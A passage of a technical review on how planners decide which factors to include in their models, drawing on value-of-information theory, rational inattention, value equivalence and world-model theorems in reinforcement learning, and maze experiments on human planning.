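The horizon H appears only in the amortised price, price/H, which is the price spread over the steps the model will serve. The table uses Δ = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and a price of 4.

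| Steps left | Amortised price | Belief needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

With eight steps or fewer, the richer model isn't worth adding even if the planner is certain that it is needed. With 40 steps, it is worth adding even when it is probably not needed. Doubling the payoffs at 10 steps lowers the required belief that the model is needed to 0.45, as doubling the horizon does. In this formula, the required belief therefore depends on a single number, the richer model's price divided by the product of the stakes and the horizon.

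However long the horizon, the required belief never falls below δ/(Δ + δ), which is 0.09 here. This limit exists because the formula treats δ as fixed. A planner that weighed its hypotheses correctly would give an unlikely rule little influence on its predictions, so δ would shrink along with p. The limit therefore doesn't contradict Good's theorem that information never hurts when there is no penalty for obtaining it. Li and colleagues prove that when expansion carries no penalty, such a planner does at least as well with the richer model as without it. They also prove that when the planner can choose at every step whether to expand, a larger penalty never turns expansion into the right choice, and a longer horizon never stops it from being the right choice. The horizon result assumes that the planner's beliefs and the workings of the environment stay the same.

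Their analysis separates believing in a richer model from having reason to adopt it. In one example, 16 observations fit the rule that numbers from 4 upwards have the label 1, except that 15 has twice had the label 0. The number 16 has not come up. The probability that a richer rule is at work is 0.71, and the probability that 15 is just an exception is 0.21. On this same evidence, the learner's best choice depends on which number comes next and how many steps are left. With a penalty of 4 for expanding the model and 30 steps left, the learner should expand at once if the next number is 2, because all the explanations agree about its label. If the next number is 16, it should wait, because the label of 16 will help to show which explanation is right. If the next number is 16 but only five steps are left, it should record 15 as an exception and leave out the richer rule.

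The amortised price covers only what the planner pays once. A factor also makes each later decision harder to compute, and a longer horizon doesn't spread that part out. If a factor is worth v in each decision, has a one-off price c and takes up r in extra reasoning every time, the planner should include it when

H·(v − r) > c

Suppose the host gives the same party many times and can reuse each refinement. If a refinement loses the host 0.005 once and another 0.001 per party in extra reasoning, refining the indoor payoffs is worthwhile from the second party on. The porch refinement takes dozens of parties to become worthwhile, because it gains barely more than 0.001 per party. Splitting rain in two never becomes worthwhile, because it gains only 0.0008 per party, less than the extra reasoning uses up.

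A longer horizon can also make an otherwise useless factor valuable. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) reviews economic models in which people choose what to pay attention to. In one kind, a person must match an action to the current state of something that changes over time, such as demand for a product. Only the current state affects today's payoff, but if future states depend on several past ones, the best information to gather usually includes something about those past states too, because it helps with later decisions. A planner that acted only once would have no reason to track past states.

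### Factors that overlap or depend on each other

In the simplest case, no factor affects the value of another. When factors overlap, higher stakes can make the best model narrower. Suppose the host can consider the sky and the air pressure, each of which adds 0.05 times the stakes and takes computing worth 1. A full forecast adds 0.20 times the stakes, takes computing worth 10, and makes the other two redundant. At stakes of 30, the best model includes the sky and the pressure, which together have a net value of 1, while the forecast has a net value of −4. At stakes of 100, the best model includes only the forecast, which has a net value of 10, compared with 8 for the other two together.

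There is still something that can't fall, provided the planner chooses the best set of factors. Let V be the value of the best model per unit of stakes and C its total price when the stakes are s, and let V′ and C′ be the same quantities at higher stakes s′. Each model is the best at its own stakes, so

sV − C ≥ sV′ − C′ and s′V′ − C′ ≥ s′V − C

Adding these gives (s′ − s)(V′ − V) ≥ 0, so V′ is at least V, and the first inequality then implies that C′ is at least C. Higher stakes therefore never lead the best planner to use a less valuable model or one that takes less computing, however the factors interact. If every factor takes the same amount of computing, the number of factors can't fall either, although which ones are included may change. If the amounts differ, as in the example, the number of factors may fall even though the total computing can't.

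The same argument applies to cheaper computing if it reduces the resources needed to model each factor in the same proportion, but often it won't. A faster computer makes it easier to reason about the wind but no easier to measure it, so a planner might replace some factors that it has to observe with others that it can calculate.

Overlap can also delay widening. The learner in the study by Li and colleagues can record an exception for a single number, which is cheaper than adding the richer rules. Exceptions fit the odd labels it has already seen just as well as a rule does, so the rule's advantage comes only from the numbers that no exception covers. Once the learner is confident of the rule, expanding is the better choice when

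n·g·H > price of expanding − price of the exceptions

where n is how many such numbers there are and g is the average loss per step from each. Suppose a rule would correct five numbers, each losing 0.05 per step, and has a price of 4. Compared with doing nothing, it is worth adding with 17 steps left. If two exceptions at 0.25 each already cover two of the numbers, it takes 24 steps. A planner with a stock of cheap patches may therefore keep its narrow model for longer, and be right to.

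How many variables a model seems to include also depends on what an observer counts. In one case that Maćkowiak and colleagues describe, the best price for a product depends on two conditions. If any kind of information is available, the manager does best to track a single index that combines the two with the right weights, since nothing else about them affects the price. A consumer choosing between two similar products might likewise track only the difference between their prices. Higher stakes would make the manager track the index more closely, but wouldn't add any variables to track.

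Factors that are useful only together cause the opposite problem. In the coin-matching game, looking at both coins is worth half the prize, but looking at only one is worth nothing. If each look subtracts 0.1 from the payoff, a planner that considers pairs should look at neither coin when the prize is below 0.4 and at both when it is above, so its model goes from no coins to two. A planner that uses the myopic estimate never looks, however large the prize, because it evaluates each look alone and so gives it a value of zero.

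*Estimating the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement* (Horsch and Poole, 2013) addresses this problem in a program that builds a decision rule by adding one observation at a time. When only a combination of observations would help, the rule's value stays flat for several steps, and a program that subtracts a penalty for each step may stop there. Horsch and Poole estimated the value of the best possible rule and divided the remaining gain equally among the refinements still available. In the coin game, dividing the 0.5 between the two looks would give each a value of 0.25, which rises with the stakes. The estimates were rough. For two maze problems whose best possible score was 1, they started at about 0.33 and reached 1.07 and 1.08 after 30 refinements.

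### When each factor makes reasoning harder

The counts in the earlier table are based on the assumption that the hundredth factor takes as much work to add as the first. The hundredth often takes much more, because the planner must also consider how it combines with the factors already in the model. If the planner must consider every pair of factors, the work of adding a new one grows in proportion to the number already there. If it must examine every combination of states, each new two-valued factor doubles the total work, so each one adds twice as much work as the one before.

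| How value falls | How the price of the next factor grows | Ratio of 1,000 | Ratio of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each time | Stays the same | 9 | 19 |
| Halves each time | Doubles each time | 5 | 10 |
| With the square of rank | Stays the same | 31 | about 1,000 |
| With the square of rank | In proportion to rank | about 10 | about 100 |
| With the square of rank | Doubles each time | 5 | 13 |

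The ratio here is the stakes divided by the cost of modeling the first factor. If each added factor costs twice as much to model as the one before, a millionfold ratio justifies only 10 or 13 factors, depending on which of the two ways their value falls. Even if every factor were equally valuable, making computing a thousand times cheaper would add only about ten. This is the strongest argument that a capable planner's model stays narrow, but it depends on the cost doubling with each factor.

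Many models avoid the doubling. Icard and Goodman suggest that the work of reasoning with a model might depend on its tree width, roughly a measure of how tangled its connections are, instead of the number of factors. A long chain in which each factor affects only the next has the lowest possible tree width for a connected model, and the work grows only in proportion to the chain's length. Adding a factor to the end of the chain takes little extra work, but adding one that affects every other factor can take much more. A planner with a lot of computing power might therefore have a model with many loosely connected parts and still leave out factors that would connect them.

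### Factors the planner can't estimate well

A planner that learns a factor's effect from past cases will get it slightly wrong, and that error can make its decisions worse. In statistical prediction, leaving a factor out adds β²σ² to the average squared error, where β is the factor's true effect and σ² is its variance. Including it adds about τ²/n, where τ² is the variance of the noise in the outcome and n is the number of past cases. If the factor contributes a hundredth as much variance as the noise, including it improves predictions only when there are more than about 100 past cases.

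Higher stakes multiply both errors by the same amount, so a planner with 50 cases should leave the factor out whether the decision is worth one dollar or a million. Cheaper computing doesn't change this either. Higher stakes can justify the effort of collecting the other cases, but those may not exist for events that have happened only a few times.

If a factor makes the planner's decisions worse, raising the stakes strengthens the case for leaving it out. In six of the eight examples Icard and Goodman list from the cycling-gloves problem, including the extra factor made the guesser do worse, by as much as 0.097. If the payoff for a correct guess were a thousand times larger, the largest loss would be 97.

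### Why widening can come in jumps

So far, the value of information has risen in proportion to the stakes, but it can rise very unevenly with how much the planner learns about a factor. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that the first small amount of information may be worth nothing. Whitmeyer (2024) explains why in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. When there are only a few actions to choose from, each is best over a range of beliefs. If a planner's belief is well inside one of these ranges, information that moves it only slightly won't change what the planner does, so that information has no value.

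The party host is in this position when the chance of rain is 0.7. A forecast then has no value unless the forecaster is right more than about 78% of the time. Its value is 0.009 at 80% accuracy, 0.069 at 90%, and 0.129 at 100%.

Suppose the host can buy accuracy at 0.004 for each percentage point above 50. A perfect forecast then costs 0.2, and at the original stakes the host should buy nothing. When the payoffs are about 1.55 times larger, the host should buy the perfect forecast, and at no level of stakes is it best to buy something in between. *Expanding Multi-Market Monopoly and Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (2021) notes that for firms, too, the best amount of experimentation may be at one extreme or the other when value has this kind of shape.

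Whitmeyer argues that the result depends on which information the planner gets. He measures the amount of information by how far it moves the planner's beliefs on average. He proves that if the planner gets the most useful information possible for each amount, the first small amount always has some value and there are never increasing returns. If it gets the least useful information possible for each amount, the first small amount is worthless for almost any starting belief.

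The reason is that a planner can get a small amount of information as a rare but clear signal. Suppose a weather service announces sun on one sunny day in ten and is otherwise silent. The host hears an announcement with probability 0.03 and then gains 0.43 by going outdoors, so the service is worth 0.0129, exactly a tenth as much as a perfect forecast. A planner that can get information in this form can learn about a factor gradually as the stakes rise, but if it has to rely on a sensor that is always somewhat wrong, it may do best to ignore the factor until the stakes justify a much better sensor.

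The way the planner pays for attention can also cause jumps. In Gabaix's model, a person can pay partial attention to a factor by adjusting only part of the way to its true value. If any attention at all has the same fixed price, the person goes from ignoring the factor to taking full account of it once its importance passes a threshold. If the price is proportional to the amount of attention, the best amount is

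m = max(0, 1 − κ/(s·μ²σ²))

where κ is the price of full attention. The factor still has no influence below a threshold, but above it the influence grows smoothly from zero. Anyone watching the person's choices would see a sudden change in the first case, and in the second might not notice the new factor for some time.

### When the price rises with the stakes

The results about higher stakes all assume that the penalty for each unit of information stays fixed. The theory of rational inattention shows what happens when it changes. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) presents the original version, in which a person's observations can affect their actions only through a channel that carries a limited number of bits. Later versions usually replace this fixed limit with a penalty, λ, for each unit of information.

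Maćkowiak and colleagues use the example of a manager who sets a price without knowing the market conditions exactly. If the manager's uncertainty about a condition is normally distributed and the loss grows with the square of the pricing error, the best amount of attention is

ξ = max(0, 1 − λ/(2r·a²σ²))

where r is the stakes, a is how much the condition affects the best price, and σ² is its variance. Attention of 0 means ignoring the condition, and 1 means knowing it exactly. Suppose a²σ² is 4 for conditions in the firm's own market and 0.4 for conditions in the wider economy, and the manager has to investigate them separately. With r and λ both equal to 1, the manager should pay attention of 0.875 to the firm's own market and none to the economy. If the stakes double, these rise to about 0.94 and 0.375, so the economy enters the model. If λ doubles as well, they go back to 0.875 and 0.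 Only the ratio of price to stakes appears in the formula, so the widening disappears completely when both grow at the same rate.

Gabaix offers a version of his model with this property. He observes that κ is measured in the same units as the payoff, so if the units double, κ arguably should too. He therefore sets κ to a fixed fraction of the total value of all the factors. A factor then gets attention only if its share of that total is larger than the fraction. If the fraction is 5%, fewer than 20 factors can qualify. In the world where each factor is worth half the last, four qualify, and where value falls with the square of rank, three do. These counts are the same however high the stakes are.

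The argument from units doesn't settle whether this describes a real planner. Measuring payoffs in cents instead of dollars multiplies both the stakes and the price of computing by 100, so it shouldn't change the model. But if a decision really becomes a hundred times more important while an hour of computing has the same price as before, the ratio of stakes to price changes. Gabaix himself recommends a fixed κ for small decisions that people give little thought to.

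The loss from thinking longer rises with the stakes in at least two situations. One is when thinking delays a decision that loses value over time. If each hour of thought loses 1% of the decision's value, a decision worth a million loses 10,000 per hour. The benefit of more thought and the loss from delay then both grow in proportion to the stakes, so higher stakes don't justify thinking longer. This could be true of a medical emergency or a race to market, but probably not of choosing where to build a bridge.

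Many tasks may also compete for the same computing power. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) describes a manager in this situation. For each unit of information, the manager gives up the value that their attention would have had in other tasks. That value hardly changes if only one decision becomes more important, but it rises if they all do.

Suppose a manager can process two bits of information and has two equally important tasks, each depending on one factor. Under the same assumptions as before, the best plan is to give each task one bit, so each factor gets attention of 0.75. If the first task becomes 16 times as important, the manager should give it both bits and ignore the second factor. If both tasks become 16 times as important, each should again get one bit, so raising both stakes equally doesn't change the plan. According to Maćkowiak and colleagues, one model of investors uses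 a fixed limit of this kind to explain how financial crises spread, since attention moves from a healthy market to a distressed one. If the model replaced the limit with a constant penalty per unit of information, the two markets would be independent.

More computing power would bring the second factor back into the model. With four bits, the manager should give three to the important task and one to the other. But extra capacity often brings extra work. If a second, identical pair of tasks comes with it, the manager should give two bits to each important task and none to the minor ones. Cheaper computing therefore widens a planner's model of a particular task only to the extent that new tasks don't use up the extra capacity.

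Rational inattention can also be least reliable when the stakes are very high. Maćkowiak and colleagues think it fits repeated decisions best, because people have had time to learn what to look at. Drivers know where to look for road signs, but if the car in front bursts a tyre and spins, they are unlikely to pick out exactly the information they need.

The value a factor must exceed to be worth modelling could also rise with the stakes, but more slowly. If this threshold grows with the square root of the stakes, making a decision a million times more important raises the ratio of stakes to threshold only a thousandfold. Suppose a factor's value falls with the square of its rank and every factor has the same threshold. A planner that starts with a ratio of 1,000 would then go from modelling 31 factors to about 1,000. It would model about 31,600 if the threshold had stayed the same, and still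 31 if the threshold had risen in proportion to the stakes.

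## How the range of goals affects what must be modelled

So far, a factor's value has depended on one decision or a series of similar ones. But a capable planner may have many different goals, and a factor that is useless for one can be essential for another. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, have asked how much of the world a planner must model to be good at a given range of goals, whatever rule it uses to choose what to include.

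### When two models are interchangeable

Suppose a robot can go through a revolving door that leads to the kitchen with probability 0.4, the hall with probability 0.2 and the garden with probability 0.4. In its current task the kitchen is worth 10, the hall 5 and the garden 0, so the door is worth 5 on average. A model in which the door always leads to the hall also gives it a value of 5. That model is wrong about where the robot will end up, but for this task it leads to the same choices as a model with the correct probabilities.

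Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two such models value equivalent. Many planning programs give each state of the world a value and then update it repeatedly:

new v(s) = E[r + γ·v(s′)]

Here s is a state, r is the reward for the next action, s′ is the next state, and γ discounts later rewards. The expectation depends on the model and on the policy, the rule for picking an action in each state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions (assignments of values to states) if they give the same update for every combination of a policy and a value function from those sets. A planner that needs only those policies and value functions can use whichever model is simpler.

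Adding tasks can reduce the choice of models. Any model that makes the kitchen and the garden equally likely is good enough for the robot's first task. If the robot is also given a task in which the hall is worth 10 and the other rooms nothing, its model must also give the hall a probability of 0.2, and only the true probabilities meet both conditions. A further task in which the garden is worth 10, the hall 5 and the kitchen 0 would add no new condition, because any model that values the door correctly for the first task also does so for this one. The number of tasks therefore matters less than whether each one adds a new condition.

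Grimm and colleagues prove that when every policy and every value function counts, only the true model is left. They also work out how quickly the alternatives disappear. With S states and A actions, a full set of transition probabilities has S·A·(S − 1) free numbers. If the planner needs m independent policies and k independent value functions, at most

S·(S·A − m·k)

of those numbers remain free. With ten states and four actions, the planner starts with 360 free numbers. Four policies and five value functions leave at most 200, and four policies and ten value functions leave none.

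To rule out every false model, a planner needs as many independent value functions as the world has states. A tiny world with ten states requires only ten, but twenty two-valued factors already produce more than a million states. Even a planner with a great many tasks could therefore have a model that is wrong about most of the world.

This freedom is most useful to a planner that can't represent the true model. Suppose the robot's model has to give one room a probability of 98% and each of the others 1%. The best statistical fit gives the 98% to the kitchen or the garden, the most likely destinations, which makes the door's value 9.85 or 0.15 in the original task. Giving it to the hall fits the data worse but makes the door's value exactly 5. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a model to data, can miss a value-equivalent model in this way. A follow-up,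 *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), attributes the problem to such methods ignoring what the planner will use the model for.

### Trading accuracy for bits

Exact equivalence is a strict standard, and a planner may be content with a model that is slightly wrong about values. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, ask how little such a planner has to learn. They use rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with how far one can compress a message if some error is acceptable:

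R(D) = min I(M; M̃), over simplified models M̃ with E[d(M, M̃)] ≤ D

M is the true world, and I(M; M̃) is the amount of information that the simplified model M̃ carries about M. The error d is the largest squared difference between the updates of M and M̃ over all the states, policies and value functions that matter. D is the average error the planner will tolerate.

In their example, a planner acts in many small worlds at once, and the reward in the nth world is at most 1/n. As an illustration, suppose there are 1,000 worlds, each with a hidden coin toss, and the planner earns 1/n for calling the nth toss correctly. Guessing every toss earns half of the maximum total reward on average. Knowing the first 100 tosses and guessing the rest raises the average to 85%, and knowing the first 500 raises it to 95%. A learner that aims to identify the true world would keep learning until it knew all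 1,000 tosses.

Arumugam and Van Roy prove that for any given tolerance, adding policies or value functions never reduces the number of bits the planner needs. If the planner's capacity is fixed, a wider range of goals can therefore only raise the error or leave it unchanged. More goals enlarge the model only if the planner has spare capacity. Suppose the planner has room for 100 coins and gets another, equally common task with the payoffs reversed, so that the last coin is worth 1 and the first is worth 1/1,000. It should now learn the 50 coins at each end. It then earns about 80% of the maximum on each task, compared with 85% when it had only one task.

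They also give an upper limit on how much a planner loses by learning a simplified world. Over K episodes of H steps each, the expected total loss is at most

√(Γ·K·R(D)) + 2KH·√D

The left-hand term is the loss while learning, and the right-hand term is the lasting loss from simplification. With H = 10 and D = 0.0001, the lasting loss is at most 0.2 per episode, out of a possible 10. The loss while learning grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so a planner that will run for many episodes should accept less error and learn more, in line with the earlier results about horizons. Γ relates the losses in an episode to how much the planner learns from it. Arumugam and Van Roy assume that Γ has an upper limit and leave the proof to later work.

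In each episode of their method, the program draws a complete world from its beliefs and then simplifies it. This leaves fewer bits to learn from experience, but the program still needs beliefs about the full world to work out which bits those are. Icard and Goodman's search for the best submodel had the same difficulty.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) adapts the approach to the study of people by adding a penalty for the information that passes from beliefs to actions. In a simulation, a planner chose among three options with expected rewards of −1, 0 and 1 and the same uncertainty about each. When the penalty was small, the planner tried all three, choosing each about as often as that option was likely to be the best. As the penalty grew, it stopped choosing the worst option, then the middle one. When the penalty was very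 large, the planner's beliefs had almost no influence, and it chose nearly at random.

### What an agent's choices reveal about its model

Value equivalence describes what a planner may leave out of its model. A separate line of work looks for what a competent agent must model, even if nobody designed it to have a model. Its best-known early result is Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970), which states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem proves much less. It shows, under strong assumptions, that the regulator's actions follow a fixed rule, which could be to do the same thing in every state.

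Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result. They consider an agent that accepts goals made up of several sub-goals in order, or a choice between such sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to repair a machine step by step or else find an engineer. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate, δ, limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

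chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

If the best possible agent would succeed half the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 45% of the time. The world has a finite number of states, and the probabilities never change. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a hatch with probability 0.7. The agent will pull it ten times and must commit to one of two outcomes, either that the hatch opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. It succeeds if the outcome it chose occurs, and its first action shows which one it chose. When r is 6, "more than 6" is the better bet, with a 65% chance. When r is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. A perfect agent therefore switches to "at most" when r reaches 7, and an observer who sees this can infer that the lever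 opens the hatch between about 65% and 74% of the time.

An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must switch at the same point, because on either side of that point the worse bet is much less than 90% as good as the better one. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch anywhere from 6 to 8, so we can infer less from its choices.

In general, if P is the probability that an action in one state leads to another, the agent's choices determine P with an error of at most

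√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

| Probability | Failure rate | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

An agent that does only a tenth as well as possible at a depth of 1,001 must still encode a fairly accurate model. An agent with longer plans must also take account of rarer events. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the permitted error is larger than the probability itself until the depth reaches about 220, so below that depth the agent can treat the event as impossible without contradicting the theorem. For an event with a probability of one in 10,000, that depth is about 22,000.

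Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from records of random behaviour, and longer records made them competent at deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. Even so, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem would predict. Here n is the greatest goal depth at which the agent's average failure rate was at most 0.04.

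The result holds only for agents with goals that take more than one step. An agent that only has to reach a particular state with its next action needs to know only which action is most likely to get there. If one lever works 90% of the time and another 80%, it pulls the first, and it would do the same if the figures were 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover any of the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect. They call these agents myopic, a term that here describes their goals and is unrelated to the myopic estimate of a computation's value.

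### Randomised agents and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that an agent that sometimes chooses at random still needs a model to succeed, as long as its failure rate is below one half. At higher failure rates, the agent could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin every time. It would always do at least half as well as possible, and its choices would reveal nothing. For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, 1,000 trials of the action limit the error to about 0.022.

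Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough when the agent doesn't randomise. Suppose a lever works with probability 0.3. The agent can bet that the next pull will work, or that the next few pulls will all fail. Three failures in a row (34%) are more likely than one success (30%), but four (24%) are less likely. An agent that bets on three failures over a success, but on a success over four failures, reveals that the probability is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

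*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the condition on performance, requiring only that the failure rate be low on average over the test goals. This fits the experiment by Richens and colleagues, in which models could still be recovered from agents that failed at some goals. The argument limits how often an agent can pick the worse of two bets. If one bet has a 65% chance of winning and the other 35%, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on that choice can pick the worse bet at most 22% of the time.

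The two extensions seem to disagree about agents that can't see the whole state of the world, but they consider different goals. Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds for these agents, even when every state looks the same. Nayebi finds that they need only the distinctions that help to predict what they will observe, and that different hidden workings can produce identical observations. The goals in Cifuentes's proof refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. The best strategy is to place the right bet and then wander at random until enough trials have happened, which works only because there is no time limit. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could perform perfectly without knowing the underlying world. Nayebi's version seems closer to the situation most planners face.

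Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study a similar case, in which the agent isn't told which of several worlds it is in. Suppose a courier works in two towns that look identical at the central junction, but the depot is to the left in one and to the right in the other. A courier who does well in both must remember something from the journey that distinguishes the towns. If the depot were to the left in both and only the side streets differed, the courier could treat them as the same place.

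Yamin and colleagues give a formula for how different the memories must be. Suppose every good route passes through the junction, a wrong turn loses at least 1, the courier's total loss in either town is at most 0.1, and the discount for the time taken to reach the junction is 0.9. The courier's memories in the two towns must then differ by at least 0.78 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). To show that the memory contains the towns' full workings, Yamin and colleagues must assume that it also supports extra goals, each testing a prediction about the next state.

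### Knowledge in pieces

No real agent is equally good at everything. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that this is unavoidable for imperfect agents that choose each action from the current state and goal alone, without randomising. For any failure rate below 1, there is a goal at some depth on which such an agent has a higher failure rate. Small shortfalls can cause this by multiplying over the stages of a task. An agent that is 99% as likely as an optimal agent to get through one stage is only 37% as likely to get through 100 such stages, and 0.004% as likely to get through 1,000.

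This limits what follows from the bound in *General agents contain world models*. For a fixed failure rate, the permitted error shrinks towards zero as the depth grows, but an imperfect agent of this kind can't keep its failure rate fixed at every depth. The proof doesn't cover agents that remember past steps, as most long goals require. The original theorem's implications for an agent that is competent up to a particular depth still hold.

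Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible chance of success depends only on that transition. If the agent does well on them, the error in its estimate is at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, this bound is 0.083 at a depth of 11, compared with 0.24 from the original theorem. However, it never falls below 0.031, so the original bound is tighter beyond a depth of about 530. The test also requires a good independent estimate of the true probability, so it is a way to audit an agent rather than to learn about the world.

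In a demonstration, an agent planned its way through a maze with 625 positions, using a model built from limited random exploration. Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at places where the agent had passed the test, and a pen and some paper at places where it had failed. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by nearly the best route, but when its task was to write on the paper, it often got stuck going in circles. This supports using the test to judge which parts of a model are reliable. Because the agent had an explicit model from the start, the demonstration doesn't show that an agent without a model would develop one.

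An observer can infer much less about an agent's model of the world from its behaviour where the agent performs badly. Lu and colleagues prove that the observer can then construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. For example, an agent that goes in circles might be planning well with a wrong map, or it might have the right map and be planning badly.

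### Which factors the goals bring in

All the theorems about what agents must know take the list of states as given and concern how accurately an agent must know the probabilities of moving between those states. They don't determine which factors the states should include.

Suppose the world consists of the lever, the hatch and a lamp that changes colour by itself. One analyst describes it with two states, hatch open and hatch shut. The theorem then implies that an agent competent at long goals knows how the lever affects the hatch. Another analyst includes the lamp, which can be red or green, and so has four states. An agent competent at every goal definable with those four states must also know how the lamp behaves. Both descriptions are correct, but an agent that cares only about the hatch has no use for the lamp. The second agent must model the lamp only because the analyst included it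 in the goals. As Nayebi puts it, no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that are "never tested by the goals".

The lamp would matter if the lever worked only when the lamp was green. The two-state description would then violate the theorem's assumptions, because the chance of opening the hatch would depend on the lamp's colour, which the state leaves out. An agent that wanted the hatch open would have a reason to watch the lamp, even though none of its goals were about the lamp. An agent can therefore need to model the factors that affect a goal's outcome as well as those the goal is about, much as in the graphical test for ruling factors out. A single goal whose outcome has many causes, such as keeping a city's water clean, may require a wider model than a hundred goals about the hatch.

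Richens and Tom Everitt proved a related theorem in 2024 about agents with only one goal. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, introduces it with the example of a thermostat. If someone connects the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will cool a room that is already too cold. To keep working after any such change, it would have to keep track of what each part does. In the theorem, the agent makes a decision that affects the rest of the world only through its payoff. Someone alters the world in one of many ways and tells the agent what has changed. If the agent always responds perfectly, then in almost all such problems its choices are enough to identify the complete causal structure of everything that affects its payoff. An agent can thus need a wide model because it has many goals, or because it must achieve one goal in very different conditions. In both cases, it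 can still ignore whatever has no effect on the outcome.

Achieving goals in an undisturbed world and coping with outside changes to it require different knowledge. Suppose two parts of the world always change in the same step. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be perfect at every goal in that world without knowing whether one part affects the other. The agent needs that knowledge if it has to cope with someone altering one of the parts.

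None of these results accounts for how much computation modelling takes. They assume a competent agent and work out what it must know. If doing well at a goal isn't worth the computation, a planner can do badly at it. Its failure rate on that goal will then be close to 1, and the theorems will place almost no constraint on that part of its model. They therefore can't show that a planner's model will widen as it gains goals unless achieving those goals is also worth the computation.

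The theorems also don't show that an agent uses its whole model each time it acts. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. Levine likewise notes that the 2024 theorem leaves open how the agent represents the model, or whether it does so at all. For example, a driver might be able to find a good route between any two towns in a country. An observer could reconstruct most of the road map by asking the driver about enough journeys, but the driver thinks about only a few roads on any one journey. Similarly, a planner with many goals may know a great deal about the world and still make each plan with a narrow model.

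## What people include and leave out when they plan

Psychologists have mostly used mazes to study how people choose what to include in a plan, because the experimenter can work out exactly what a planner needs to consider. Economists have tested whether people think longer and decide better when more money is at stake.

### Which obstacles people notice in a maze

Ho and colleagues tested a theory called value-guided construal on 825 people online. It holds that people plan with the simplified version of a task that has the best payoff after subtracting 1 for every object it includes. Participants used the arrow keys to move a blue dot through a grid maze to a goal. Every maze had the same cross-shaped wall in the middle and its own arrangement of blue obstacles.

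Each move also subtracts 1, so an obstacle belongs in the construal only if considering it saves more than one move. Ho and colleagues assumed that people usually choose the best construal but sometimes one that is nearly as good. In their model, people are about 22,000 times as likely to choose a construal as one that is worse by 1, but only 2.7 times as likely if the difference is 0.1. The predicted chance that people represent an obstacle is the sum of the probabilities of all the construals that contain it.

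In the first experiment, 161 people solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles each. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. The ratings were higher for the obstacles that, according to the theory, people should represent.

People may simply have remembered the obstacles they moved past, so in the next experiment the obstacles disappeared after the first move, and half of the trials ended after the second. The predictions still held for the 162 people in this experiment. Another 156 people solved mazes in which some important obstacles were far from the best route. For example, an obstacle that blocks a tempting shortcut matters even though a good plan never goes near it. Half of this group then saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze. They were better at remembering distant obstacles that mattered than nearby ones that didn't.

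Two control groups saw the same mazes without having to plan. One group looked at each maze for as long as a planner had, while waiting for a red dot to appear. The other followed a trail of breadcrumbs along a planner's route. Their answers to the same memory questions explained only part of what the planners remembered, and the theory explained some of the rest.

Finally, 346 people had to uncover the obstacles one at a time by moving the mouse over them. The theory predicted which obstacles they would uncover and how long they would look at each. The table shows how much of the variation between obstacles (R²) the theory explained in all these experiments.

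| Measure | Main mazes | Mazes with important distant obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness, obstacles visible while moving | 0.53 | not tested |
| Awareness, obstacles hidden while moving | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Correct recall | not tested | 0.87 |
| Confidence in recall | not tested | 0.81 |
| Whether people uncovered the obstacle | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| How long they looked at it | 0.30 | 0.48 |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the theory fits, because they come from a version in which people can revise their construal as they plan, with settings chosen to fit each measure as closely as possible. They also describe averages over many people, so they don't show how well the theory predicts any one person.

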